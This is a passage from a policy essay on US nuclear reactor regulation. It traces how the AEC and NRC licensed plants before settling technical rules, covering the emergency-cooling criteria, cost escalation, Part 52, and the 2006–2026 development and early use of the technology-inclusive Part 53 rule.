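Grennan and Town (2020) reached a more favourable view of testing before sale in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. Using an economic model of device testing, they found American policy indistinguishable from the one that would produce the greatest total benefit. In their model, the European Union, whose requirements were looser at the time, would have gained from more testing. They studied high-risk heart devices, while many of the devices Rogers studied were simple products such as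 ventilator tubing, so both sets of findings can be right. Grennan and Town also found that monitoring devices after sale could add to the benefit. Such monitoring would help a regulator notice if it had relaxed its requirements too soon.

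## Water-cooled reactors: plants ordered before the rules were settled

The FDA had approved four drug-coated stents before it published criteria for them, and the next company could still adapt its application. American nuclear regulators also examined designs before they wrote general technical rules, but a reactor takes years to build and is hard to alter halfway through. By 1971, when they set numerical limits for the accident that worried them most, eleven plants were running and more than fifty applications were under review.

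### Licensing without technical rules

The civilian nuclear power era began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, according to the NRC's *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*. The act made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. In 1955 AEC commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that nuclear power's benefits would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

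In 1956 the AEC issued Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, which set out how to apply for a reactor licence but contained few technical requirements. As at Kemmerer, a company needed one permit to build the plant and a separate licence to operate it. It could get the construction permit without a complete design if there was "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the reactor without threatening public health. As Walker explains in *Containing the Atom* (1992), this allowed construction to begin before anyone had answered all the technical questions.

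Reviewers judged each application separately. The AEC's staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, examined it, and a three-member licensing board then held a public hearing. In the first decade of commercial power, the reviewers had few written technical requirements of any kind, although Schuett and colleagues describe American nuclear regulation as starting with specific requirements.

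This was manageable while plants were small and few. The first privately owned commercial reactor, Dresden I in Illinois, produced 180 megawatts. In 1965 its owner proposed a second unit of 715 megawatts, and a year later the advisory committee was considering a 916-megawatt reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City. Designers were extrapolating from much smaller machines. Orders were also arriving faster than the AEC could hire reviewers, and in November 1966 the head of its licensing division complained that his staff was "swamped".

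### The industry asks for written criteria

In December 1964 the licensing board for Oyster Creek, a plant planned for New Jersey, decided that the application lacked enough data to show that the reactor could run safely at its full design power. The board granted the permit but demanded more evidence within six months. The AEC's staff and the advisory committee had both found the application satisfactory. Harold Price, who headed the regulatory staff, protested that the board wanted some details that no applicant had ever been required to supply at any stage. The commissioners upheld the board but agreed that applicants needed clearer guidance.

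In January 1965 the AEC appointed a panel to review its procedures. Most of the members worked for nuclear companies or consulted for them. The panel reported that a company had to allow at least a year to get a construction permit, and it wanted to cut this to about six months. It saw an "immediate need for criteria" that would make licensing more predictable and give opponents less room to raise irrelevant objections. The industry asked for a general rule because it was uncertain what the AEC would demand.

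### Drafting the General Design Criteria

The AEC's staff published 27 draft criteria for comment in November 1965. Most set an aim and left the method to the designer. An earlier draft, for example, required a plant's equipment to keep working through the worst earthquakes, floods and winds expected at its site. The industry generally approved, and the staff began using the criteria informally.

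Within a year the draft was out of date, because the reviewers had found a serious weakness in large reactors. Control rods can stop the nuclear reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 7 percent as much as before the shutdown. At Oyster Creek, designed for 1,600 megawatts of heat, that would be 112 megawatts. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, this heat could melt the fuel. Engineers had relied on the containment building, a shell of steel or concrete, to hold the radioactive material in. But the new reactors produced much more heat, and manufacturers hadn't enlarged the containment in proportion. In 1966 the advisory committee concluded that molten fuel might melt through the building's concrete floor or cause an explosion that burst the building.

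The committee raised the problem while reviewing Dresden III, a copy of Dresden II. One member had expected the review to be very easy. The committee had already approved Dresden II without appreciating the design's most important hazard, and by then that reactor was under construction. General Electric, which was supplying both reactors, agreed to add another emergency cooling system to each.

People who think designs should come before rules can fairly cite this episode. The 1965 criteria mentioned emergency cooling but put more weight on containment. If the AEC had made them binding at once, its rule would have emphasized the wrong safeguard. The review of an actual large reactor revealed the mistake in time to correct the rule, but Dresden II's builders still had to change their plans.

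The staff published a new draft of 70 criteria in July 1967, with far more on emergency cooling. The reactor developer Atomics International (1967) praised the "very fruitful effort" behind it. But Westinghouse and the industry's trade association each proposed changes to 68 of the 70 criteria, objecting mostly to imprecise words such as "appropriate" and "considerable". The staff replied that it had chosen such words to allow for engineering judgement.

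The AEC adopted a final set of 55 criteria in February 1971. Criterion 35 required "a system to provide abundant emergency core cooling" without specifying how much cooling was abundant (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Stephen Hanauer, a member of the advisory committee, had called an earlier draft "pious platitudes" and expected "no quantum jump in safety" from it, though he saw no great harm in issuing it.

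Existing designs limited what the criteria could require. The advisory committee wanted containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed, but no available design could guarantee that, so the final wording was vaguer. The staff also dropped a requirement for rapid insertion of control rods after finding that, under one interpretation, some reactors couldn't meet it. Regulators who wait for real designs learn what is practical, but they may become reluctant to write a rule that those designs would fail.

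The drafts influenced licensing long before the AEC adopted any of them. At Browns Ferry in Alabama, where one company was building three reactors, reviewers compared the first two with the 27 criteria of 1965 and the third with the 70 criteria of 1967, though neither set was yet legally in force.

### Emergency cooling fails in a test

Once the AEC could no longer count on containment, public safety depended on emergency cooling working as designed. A task force appointed in 1966, about half of it from industry, concluded that existing systems were reliable enough but recommended more research. The AEC's staff thought that conclusion too optimistic because the available test data didn't adequately cover the question.

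The main experiment was to be the Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, in which researchers would drain the coolant from a small working reactor in Idaho. The AEC had hoped to have the reactor ready by 1965, but by early 1970 it expected the most important tests in late 1974. The project was delayed because the contractor had managed it badly and the AEC had changed the project's purpose and imposed strict quality standards. Money was also short. Spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971, partly because the AEC gave priority to a new type of reactor that would produce more fuel than it used.

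Federal budget officials asked why the AEC needed more safety research on reactors it was already licensing, and manufacturers asked much the same. The designs-first case depends on the regulator learning from early approvals, but each approval made it harder for the AEC to justify paying for the experiments it could have learned most from.

In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho ran four smaller tests in preparation for LOFT. They heated a model core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the same break.

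The model was a poor copy of a power reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144. It had one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, which gave the water more ways to reach the core. The tests therefore didn't show that emergency cooling would fail in a real plant. But nobody had predicted the result, and that failure cast doubt on the calculations that manufacturers and regulators used to judge every plant.

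Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory had meanwhile studied the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel. Overheated cladding reacts with steam, which produces more heat and makes the metal brittle. If the tubes shatter, the fuel can collapse into a mass that water can't flow through. Manufacturers said cladding would survive up to 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit. In the Oak Ridge tests, it became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500 degrees, or 35 minutes at 1,950.

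### The interim criteria of 1971

The AEC at first tried to keep the Idaho results to itself while a task force of its senior staff studied them. The Washington Post reported them on 26 May 1971. On 19 June, before the task force had finished, the AEC announced interim criteria that took effect immediately. An applicant had to show by calculation that after the worst pipe break:

- the cladding would get no hotter than 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit;
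- no more than 1 percent of it would react with water or steam;
- water would cool it before it became brittle.

The calculation also had to assume that all the emergency water injected while the reactor was losing its coolant would miss the core.

The criteria gave a practical meaning to the word "abundant" in Criterion 35 four months after the AEC adopted that criterion. Walker argues that the AEC hurried mainly for political reasons. It wanted to avoid licensing delays, reassure its licensing boards, and have an answer ready for congressional hearings that began three days later.

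Companies with finished or nearly finished plants had to adapt. The AEC gave owners of reactors licensed before 1968 until July 1974 to improve their emergency cooling, which hardly existed in some of the older plants. Owners of newer plants had three months to submit an analysis. Some reactors could meet the temperature limit only by running at lower power. Early estimates of the reduction were 7 or 8 percent for two reactors at Turkey Point in Florida and 2 percent for the second unit at Indian Point. On a 700-megawatt plant, 8 percent is 56 megawatts that the owner has paid for and can't sell. Running at lower power was still much cheaper than rebuilding the plant, and manufacturers didn't consider the criteria unreasonable.

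The interim criteria didn't satisfy the critics. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had recently turned to environmental issues, said emergency cooling was likely to fail and called for a halt to new operating licences. Scientists at Oak Ridge privately doubted that the 2,300-degree limit would always keep cladding from becoming brittle. Their own tests had shown that lower temperatures could also make it brittle if they lasted long enough. Although the criteria were meant to reassure licensing boards, the board for Indian Point's second unit decided in December 1971 that it didn't have enough information to license the plant.

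The AEC was already considering changes to the criteria. In the same month, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards finished reviewing proposed amendments, as it noted in its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972).

### The long hearing and the final rule

The AEC held a single public hearing on a permanent emergency-cooling rule for all water-cooled plants, rather than leaving opponents to contest the issue in one licensing case after another. The hearing ran from 27 January 1972 to 25 July 1973, with about six months of actual sessions. AEC staff, utilities, manufacturers and opponents took part. The staff gave its final position in the *Concluding Statement of the Regulatory Staff* (Atomic Energy Commission, 1973). In Physics Today that August, Leeper (1973) argued that computer simulations, checked against a variety of experiments, gave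 assurance that emergency cooling would work.

The AEC announced its final rule in December 1973. It lowered the limit on cladding temperature to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit and added a requirement that oxidation, the reaction with steam that makes the metal brittle, affect no more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness at any point. These limits were performance-based, but the rule also prescribed much of the calculation method, including pessimistic assumptions about heat and the flow of water.

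The AEC had set the interim temperature limit in a hurry, but two years of argument changed it by only 100 degrees. The oxidation limit, however, dealt with damage that builds up over time, which a temperature limit alone would miss. LOFT finally ran its first test with a nuclear core in 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than researchers had predicted. The final rule had probably been stricter than necessary, but the NRC took more than fourteen years to relax it. In 1988 it allowed companies to use more realistic calculations instead of the pessimistic ones.

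Existing plants kept running throughout the dispute. Opponents argued that the interim criteria were inadequate and asked the AEC to shut down 20 of the plants or reduce their power, but it refused. Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975. The court noted that the interim criteria and the General Design Criteria aimed at the same standard of "abundant emergency core cooling". The broad principle had been of little use to designers, but it helped the agency defend its more detailed rule.

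The rule didn't suit every reactor, even though the AEC had experience with dozens of water-cooled designs. TerraPower later sought an exemption from the cooling analysis the rule required.

It is hard to say whether the AEC would have done better to settle its rules before companies ordered plants. A binding rule in 1965 would have relied too heavily on containment. Waiting made the rule better, but the AEC let companies begin dozens of large plants in the meantime and gave too few resources to the tests that might have settled the matter sooner. If it had approved only a few large reactors until LOFT was finished, it would still have learned from real designs and had far fewer plants to correct. But it was also responsible for promoting nuclear power, and it feared disrupting the surge in orders.

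### How much changing requirements cost

Building reactors became much more expensive during these years, and many people blamed changing rules. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that the cost of a nuclear plant per kilowatt, after inflation, rose by 142 percent between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68 percent for coal plants. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to stricter safety requirements.

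Komanoff linked these requirements to the growth of the industry. If the number of reactors doubles and each one's risk of an accident stays the same, the country can expect twice as many accidents. Regulators who want to keep the total from rising have to halve that risk. If he was right, even an excellent early rule would have needed tightening as companies built more plants.

In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian put more blame on the industry's supporters. They argued that early cost estimates reflected hope more than experience, and that opponents used licensing to fight a larger political battle over nuclear power. Some of the apparent cost increase therefore came from correcting estimates that had always been too low. Clearer technical criteria would not have ended the political battle, since many opponents objected to the technology itself.

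*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed recent study, covering five decades of American construction, including 107 plants. According to Van Doren's summary in *Nuclear Power*, costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, whereas in most industries costs fall as companies gain experience. MIT News reports that later plants based on an existing design cost more than the first one, so repeating a design that the regulator had already approved didn't save money.

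Eash-Gates and colleagues found that safety rules were only part of the reason costs rose. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation accounted for only some of that increase. Workers also installed materials much more slowly than the industry expected.

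These findings reduce the blame on regulators but don't remove it. A new requirement can force builders to redo finished work, which lowers productivity, and extra inspections need extra supervisors. Some of the "soft" costs may therefore have come from regulation. The study also left out interest, because it measured the cost of plants as if they had been built overnight. A company that has borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent and then waits two years for a licence owes another $210 million, even if the regulator requires no changes.

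None of these studies isolates the effect of writing the rules late. From 1979, American plants also had to meet new requirements introduced after the Three Mile Island accident. The record suggests that changing requirements during construction added a good deal to costs, though probably less than half the total increase after 1976.

### Part 52: approving the design before construction

In 1989 the NRC adopted Part 52, an optional licensing procedure meant to settle safety questions before construction. A manufacturer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a utility can get early approval for a site. The utility can then apply for a combined licence, which covers building and operating the plant. Before the reactor starts, the NRC checks that the finished plant meets the acceptance criteria listed in the licence. Part 52 also limits the NRC's power to demand later changes to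 a certified design (NRC, *Early site permits, standard design certifications, and combined licenses*).

Under Part 52, the design still comes before its detailed approval, but both come before construction. Part 52 left in place the technical requirements that the AEC and NRC had developed for water-cooled reactors, which is why the NRC later had to provide a different set of rules in Part 53.

The NRC certified two designs in 1997 and a third, Westinghouse's AP600, in 1999. No American utility built any of them, although the manufacturers had removed much of the uncertainty about demand.

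Westinghouse's larger AP1000 did find buyers. The NRC certified it in 2006, but Westinghouse then asked for changes, and in 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large aircraft crash. The NRC approved a revised design in December 2011. In early 2012 it issued combined licences for two AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia and two at Summer in South Carolina. These were the first new reactors to go from licence to construction under the procedure.

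Westinghouse had not finished the detailed engineering for either project when construction began, and suppliers delivered faulty or late components. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and Summer's owners abandoned their reactors that year. Vogtle's reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the project's cost rose from roughly $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

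The owners had known the NRC's main requirements since 2012 and didn't have to seek the second licence that Part 50 would have required after construction. But approving the design in such detail made it harder to change. To depart from certain parts of it, builders at Vogtle had to ask the NRC to amend the licence, even if the change would make the plant easier to build and no less safe.

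## Other reactor types: the argument over a general rule, 2006 to 2026

Part 52 changed the licensing procedure but kept the technical requirements for water-cooled reactors. In 2006 the NRC's staff proposed a general rule for reactors of every type. The agency debated whether to write such a rule before it had a real design to review. It chose to wait, but the designs never arrived. Congress ordered a rule in 2019, and the NRC finished it in March 2026.

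### Where the water-reactor rules stop fitting

The 1973 emergency-cooling rule sets limits for the fuel's metal cladding, which some other reactor types don't have. The fuel in a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor consists of tiny grains, each sealed in layers of carbon and ceramic, packed into graphite balls or blocks. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is dissolved in the coolant, so it is liquid even in normal operation. Engineers can't apply the cladding limits to either design, so someone has to decide what counts as dangerous fuel damage in each and how to measure it.

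Containment is another example. A water-cooled reactor keeps its water under pressure. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water flashes into steam, and the containment building has to withstand the steam's pressure. Sodium stays liquid at low pressure, and Power Magazine quotes the NRC's finding that Kemmerer's coolant system provides "no driving force" to blow radioactive material out of the reactor. A pressure-resistant shell is therefore less useful for a sodium plant, which has to guard against sodium fires instead. Designers of gas-cooled reactors argue that the coatings on the fuel already provide much of the protection that a containment building would.

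### The plan of 2006

The staff planned an alternative to Part 50, already numbered Part 53, that any type of reactor could use. One objective was to "promote stability and predictability in the long term", which is the main benefit claimed for writing rules first. In March 2006 the commissioners let the staff seek public comment on the idea, and the comment period closed at the end of December (Reyes 2007, *Staff Recommendations Regarding a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Revision*).

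The plan was based on a technical document called the Framework, which relied heavily on *probabilistic risk assessment*. In this method, engineers list the chains of failures that could cause an accident, then estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. Rules for water-cooled reactors rely more on fixed assumptions. Under the *single-failure criterion*, for instance, a designer assumes that one component fails, however unlikely that is, and shows that the safety system still works. The Framework would have used estimates of each accident's frequency and consequences instead.

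Ten parties commented: the industry's trade association, three engineering societies, four reactor companies, an alliance of plant operators and one individual. They generally liked this approach but disputed details. For very rare accidents, expected between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million years of a reactor's operation, the Framework required 95 percent confidence that a design met the limit. Commenters wanted to use the average estimate. The choice could decide whether a design passed. If the dose limit were 25 rem, and the calculations gave an average of 10 rem but exceeded 60 in one case out of ten, the design would pass on the average but fail at 95 percent confidence.

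The commenters largely agreed that the NRC should write a rule for future reactors but should not begin yet. Most wanted the staff to draft some requirements and try them out while licensing a reactor not cooled by water. They disagreed about whether the eventual requirements should cover all reactor types or be specific to each, and thought the trial would help answer that too.

The commenters also had a commercial reason to favor waiting. Several sold or operated water-cooled reactors, and most told the NRC to give high priority to the next generation of that type. But one commenter, the South African company PBMR (Pty) Ltd., was developing the gas-cooled Pebble Bed Modular Reactor and had an obvious use for a rule that fitted it. None of the ten was an environmental group or state government.

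The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, whose 1966 review of a real plant had exposed the weakness of containment, gave similar advice. In April 2007 it recommended that the staff finish the Framework and test it on the pebble-bed design. The staff had already tried the Framework on a water-cooled reactor, but the gas-cooled pebble-bed design would be a harder test because it protects its fuel, cools its core and confines radioactive material differently. In May the committee supported the staff's decision not to propose a rule.

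In June 2007 the staff asked the commissioners to defer the rule until either PBMR applied for approval of its design or the government finished a licensing strategy for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant, a demonstration reactor planned by the Department of Energy.

### The commissioners vote to wait

The commissioners agreed unanimously, and the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) gives their reasons. Dale Klein, the chairman, thought it was premature to write a rule without "a demonstrable need" for one. He expected the next applications to be for water-cooled plants, which could all use Part 52. He found the Framework appealing but wanted the staff to test it on a real design. Gregory Jaczko had voted against the plan in 2006. He considered it an inefficient use of the agency's staff and unlikely to help with any reactor a utility would soon want to build.

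Peter Lyons also voted to wait, though he called the rule a valuable initiative. He noted a strong consensus among the commenters that new plants should at least meet the NRC's *quantitative health objectives*. Under these goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying from cancer. About one American in 500 dies of cancer each year, so the second goal allows roughly two extra deaths a year per million neighbours.

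Deferring the rule made economic sense at the time, because the NRC expected hardly any reviews of the reactors the rule would cover. But deferral saved little money in the short run, since the staff had budgeted the equivalent of only 1.2 full-time employees for the rule in fiscal 2008.

### McGaffigan's case for one framework per type

Edward McGaffigan, the fourth commissioner, doubted that anyone could write useful criteria for all advanced reactors at once. He wanted a detailed framework for each type, written when utilities or the Department of Energy were close to building one. After that, the staff could attempt a general framework, which he compared to physicists' "unified field theories". He accepted that the existing rules were inadequate for reactors not cooled by water, and that the NRC might soon need something better.

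He argued on technical grounds that some reactor types would have larger safety margins than water-cooled reactors and others would have smaller ones. A high-temperature gas-cooled reactor would have significantly larger margins. He expected smaller margins at a complex the Department of Energy was then considering, which would combine a liquid-metal reactor with plants for reprocessing and making fuel. If the NRC added up the risks of the whole complex, some of the proposed sites might not meet its safety goals.

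A supporter of a technology-inclusive rule can correctly answer that the same limit on harm could apply to both, and the riskier plant would have to do more to meet it. But a developer also needs to know which accidents to analyse and what evidence the regulator will accept, and those depend on the type of reactor. McGaffigan was asking for that detail, which a general rule can't easily supply.

He predicted that long after he and his colleagues had left, even with the gas-cooled framework in place, the NRC would probably need a framework for another type, such as liquid-metal reactors, more urgently than a general rule. Nineteen years later, the NRC approved TerraPower's plant, which is cooled by liquid sodium. It was the first commercial reactor without water cooling that the agency had approved in more than 40 years.

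### The designs that never came

The licensing strategy for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant went to Congress in August 2008. One of the two conditions had been met, and the staff had promised a recommendation on the rule within six months. But Borchardt (2009), in *Staff Approach Regarding a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Revision to Part 50*, told the commissioners that the staff would continue to wait, and now wanted to be well into the review of an actual licence application before proposing anything.

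The staff had a respectable reason, since the strategy revealed little about whether the Framework would work. It called for adapting the existing water-reactor requirements to the demonstration plant, with less reliance on risk assessment than the Framework proposed. A proper test needed a developer willing to take part and share its full risk assessment, and only PBMR had proposed a licensing approach of that kind.

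But the NRC was also doing little to learn from the designs it had. PBMR had sent it four detailed papers in 2006 and answered the staff's questions about them in March 2008. A year later, the staff still lacked the resources to finish evaluating the papers. The NRC planned to assign the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee to testing the Framework in fiscal 2009, and 1.1 in fiscal 2010. The more thorough part of the test was to begin in 2013, alongside a licence review due to end in 2017.

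Neither project led to a licence application. South Africa's government stopped funding the pebble-bed reactor in 2010, and in 2011 the US Department of Energy decided not to take the Next Generation Nuclear Plant into its next phase. A shortage of money and partners hurt both projects more than a lack of rules did, so an NRC rule probably wouldn't have saved them.

The NRC's mistake was to tie its work on the rule to two projects it didn't control, without setting a date to reconsider if those projects failed. This is the indefinite delay that Cortez feared, though it did less harm here than it could with software. No unexamined reactor ran in the meantime, and few if any developers were ready to use the rule. Some may have decided not to apply because there was no suitable route to a licence, but there is no way to know how many.

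### Congress orders the rule

The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, signed in January 2019, ended the argument about whether to start writing a general rule by requiring the NRC to create an optional, technology-inclusive set of rules for advanced reactors by the end of 2027. In October 2020 the commissioners told the staff to go ahead, and the staff began publishing drafts for comment.

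By 2022 the draft contained two alternatives. Framework A required a probabilistic risk assessment, and Framework B was for applicants who didn't want to prepare one. People who wanted less regulation and people who wanted more both attacked the drafts, sometimes over the same passages.

The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research group that supports nuclear power, told the commissioners to start again. According to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Breakthrough Institute tells NRC to “go back to the drawing board”* (2022), the group complained that the text was twice as long as either existing rulebook because the staff had largely copied the old requirements and added new ones. For example, the draft required several barriers against the release of radiation, as if every reactor were a large water-cooled one. Breakthrough wanted the NRC to set a clear limit on radiation exposure and leave applicants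 to show how they would stay within it.

It also criticized a simplified option the staff had added for some small reactors. An applicant could avoid a full risk assessment by assuming that the worst accident happened every year. If the accident would really happen once in a million years, this assumption exaggerates the risk a millionfold. Only a reactor whose worst accident released almost nothing could pass. The option had some logic, since such a reactor would need little further analysis, but few developers were likely to qualify.

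Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that the draft would weaken protection. In *Comments on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Part 53 Preliminary Proposed Rule Language* (2022), he objected that the NRC did not require new reactors to be safer than existing ones. He thought risk-based relief made sense only for applicants with a sound risk assessment, and accused the industry of trying to get it without doing the assessment.

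The sharpest disagreement was over the health objectives, which had been the point of agreement in 2007. The draft turned them from a policy goal into a legal requirement. Breakthrough said reactor developers could not comply with them. Lyman said they were far too easy to meet and that the NRC should tighten them at least tenfold. A study of the Vogtle plant had found that the plant's risk of causing fatal cancers was about one-hundredth of the objective. A new reactor could therefore be much more likely than today's plants to suffer core damage and still satisfy the rule.

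These complaints are less contradictory than they look, because a limit can be lax for a reactor with a long history and still be very hard for a new one to prove it meets. The operator of an established plant can calculate from long records that it is well within the objectives. The developer of a new type has far fewer records to work from, and nobody could check the result by counting deaths, because two extra cancer deaths among a million people would be too few to detect among the 2,000 that occur there anyway.

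### Lyman's alternative

Lyman would have abandoned Part 53 and added an appendix for each kind of design to the existing rulebooks. Each appendix would list the requirements that didn't apply, such as the emergency-cooling rule, and replace any that served a safety purpose. It would also name a standard set of accidents to analyse, but applicants would still have to search systematically for hazards outside that set.

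He thought the task manageable because new designs were less diverse than people supposed. Most used liquid metal, gas or molten salt as coolant, and engineers had studied some of the types for decades. Much of the old rulebook could stay unchanged. The General Design Criteria, for instance, already served only as guidance for reactors not cooled by water. Keeping most of the text would also make it easier for the public to see whether a new version lowered the level of safety.

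McGaffigan had wanted much the same thing, though his reasons were to save effort and to prevent a general weakening of the rules. Their approach has trouble with designs that cross categories. Kairos Power's Hermes, a test reactor in Tennessee, combines the coated fuel of a gas-cooled reactor with a molten-salt coolant. Its developer would have needed parts of two appendices and some way to reconcile them. Still, handling a few such designs might take less work than writing an entirely new rulebook.

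Lyman also wanted clearer rules about prototypes. The existing regulation lets an applicant show that a novel safety feature works by testing a prototype or by other evidence, such as analysis and smaller tests. He wanted the NRC to require a prototype by default and set detailed criteria for accepting other evidence, so that applicants would learn early which they needed. He argued that if the NRC raised the matter only during the licence review, it would find it very hard to insist on a prototype that would delay the project for years. The Atomic Energy Commission had faced a similar difficulty when it kept licensing large plants while waiting for LOFT.

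### What an applicant must show under Part 53

The staff dropped Framework B before the formal proposal of October 2024, but complaints continued. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Stakeholder Consensus on Proposed Part 53 Major Topics* (2025) reported broad agreement that major parts of the proposal still needed revision. In separate comments, the Alliance (2025) asked the NRC to accept a wider range of methods for assessing risk, as a 2024 law had directed. The final rule accepted a wider range and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026).

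Part 53 covers fission plants of any type, while the NRC is dealing with fusion machines separately. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* explains that an applicant has to build a safety case for its own design. In outline, the work has four steps:

- The applicant identifies what could go wrong, using a probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic method.
- It defines the functions that protect the public, such as removing heat or holding in radioactive material.
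- It shows that the plant's equipment and procedures will perform those functions with enough margin.
- It supports this with analysis, test programmes, prototypes, operating experience or some combination of them.

For a sodium-cooled plant, one entry on the list might be a pipe leaking sodium into a room where it can burn. The developer would estimate how often that could happen and what it might damage, then show that the reactor could still shut down and lose its heat safely.

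Applicants don't have to meet the single-failure criterion. NRC's *Part 53* also lists the traditional aircraft crash assessment as no longer required, because applicants must already assess a full range of unplanned events. K&L Gates notes that the NRC left out a proposed requirement to keep radiation as low as reasonably achievable and relied on its general radiation rules instead. Applicants must still provide *defence in depth*, which means several independent protections, so that public safety doesn't depend on any single feature.

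Breakthrough wanted most of these changes, and few of Lyman's proposals survived. Its main remaining complaint is that the NRC never clearly defined "safe enough". The final rule refers to the health objectives without making them binding, and applicants can propose their own overall measures of risk. Breakthrough expects most applicants to use the familiar measures to avoid trouble. The NRC made the rule suit more designs partly by leaving out a numerical safety target that developers could have aimed for.

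### The estimated savings

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Final Rule* (2026) estimates the rule's net savings at about $152 million over 66 years, discounted at 7 percent a year. At that rate, a dollar saved ten years from now counts as about 51 cents. At 3 percent, the total is $203 million. Industry would receive more than four-fifths of the savings and the NRC the rest. Much of the savings comes from exemption requests that companies won't have to write and the NRC won't have to review.

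These are small sums for an industry in which a single licence can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A 2023 draft analysis, reported in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), estimated that the rule could save industry and the agency between $53.6 million and $68.2 million on one applicant. The final total therefore equals the savings from about two or three such applicants. The NRC says it deliberately assumed few applicants, and that each additional one would increase the benefit.

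The agency compared issuing the rule with leaving the old rulebooks alone, and treated its own cost of preparing the rule as already spent. That is the correct way to decide whether to issue a finished rule, but it can't show whether the rule was worth starting, which was the question in 2007. The comparison also depends on the old rulebooks staying awkward to use for new designs. If the NRC improves Part 50, the new rule's advantage over it will shrink.

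### Which rulebook developers have used

Kemmerer received its permit under Part 50 in March 2026. In November the NRC approved Long Mott, a plant of four gas-cooled reactors that the chemical company Dow and the developer X-energy plan to build in Texas. Kovaleski's *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor* describes this as the year's third construction permit for an advanced reactor. Long Mott also used Part 50, according to POWER's *NRC Clears Long Mott's Environmental Review on a Faster Path*. The year's other permit almost certainly came under an older rulebook too, because Part 53 had been in force for little more than six months. The NRC had also approved construction of Hermes under Part 50 in 2023.

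The simplest explanation is that Part 53 was still a draft when TerraPower applied in March 2024 and Long Mott's owner applied in March 2025. Neither could sensibly wait for a rule whose contents and date were uncertain.

Applicants also needed Part 53 less than the poor fit of the old rules suggests. In 2020 the NRC endorsed the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry method that uses risk to choose which accidents to analyse and which equipment to treat as important for safety. Applicants can use it under Part 50. TerraPower was the first power-reactor applicant to base a whole licence application on it, and Long Mott used it too. Much of what the staff had hoped to achieve with a general rule in 2006 thus reached applicants as guidance, six years before Part 53, although TerraPower still needed exemptions.

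It is unclear whether anyone had submitted a full application under Part 53 by December 2026. An NRC official said in March that several developers had expressed interest. Tomorrow's World Today's *Nuclear Startup Seeks Licensing For its Thorium-Fueled Reactors* (2026) reports that AMPERA, a start-up designing small thorium-fuelled reactors, told the NRC that it wanted to use the new rule. Such a notice commits the company to very little.

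Other developers have reasons not to use Part 53 yet. An applicant under Part 53 can reuse technical work from an earlier application but can't directly cite an approval given under Part 50 or Part 52, which makes switching harder for a company that has already started. Guidance is also uneven. In slides for its members, the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026) called the guidance well established for companies using the Licensing Modernization Project, but guidance on the alternative risk methods was still an early draft. Developers had pressed for those alternatives, which are for now the least predictable part of the rule.

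Some companies prefer familiar rules. First American Nuclear designed its lead-bismuth-cooled reactor for the existing standards. Tomorrow's World Today's *Plans Released For Advanced Reactors That Could Power 1.5 Million Homes* quotes the company's chief executive, Mike Reinboth, as saying that the country "can't afford to wait". A rule written to suit unusual reactors may thus fail to attract even a company building one, if nobody has yet been through the new process.

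Congress has tried to overcome this reluctance with an award that covers the licensing costs of the first applicant to complete the Part 53 process. The award makes sense because later applicants will learn from the first one's experience how the NRC interprets the rule.

### The executive order and the staff losses

Part 53 arrived during a much larger, wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, which President Trump ordered in May 2025. His Executive Order 14300 also set an 18-month limit for reviews like Long Mott's, and the NRC finished that review on time. The Kemmerer review, which began a year before the order, was about as quick. Both reviews were fast by the agency's past standards, and neither used Part 53.

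This will make the rule's effect hard to measure. Jeremy Bowen, an NRC official, expects approvals under Part 53 to take 18 months or less and thinks applications could cost half as much or less. But an 18-month review would now show mainly that the agency was obeying the order. It would be fair evidence for the rule if a design got through Part 53 with less work than a similar design needed under Part 50, and reviewers didn't miss more problems.

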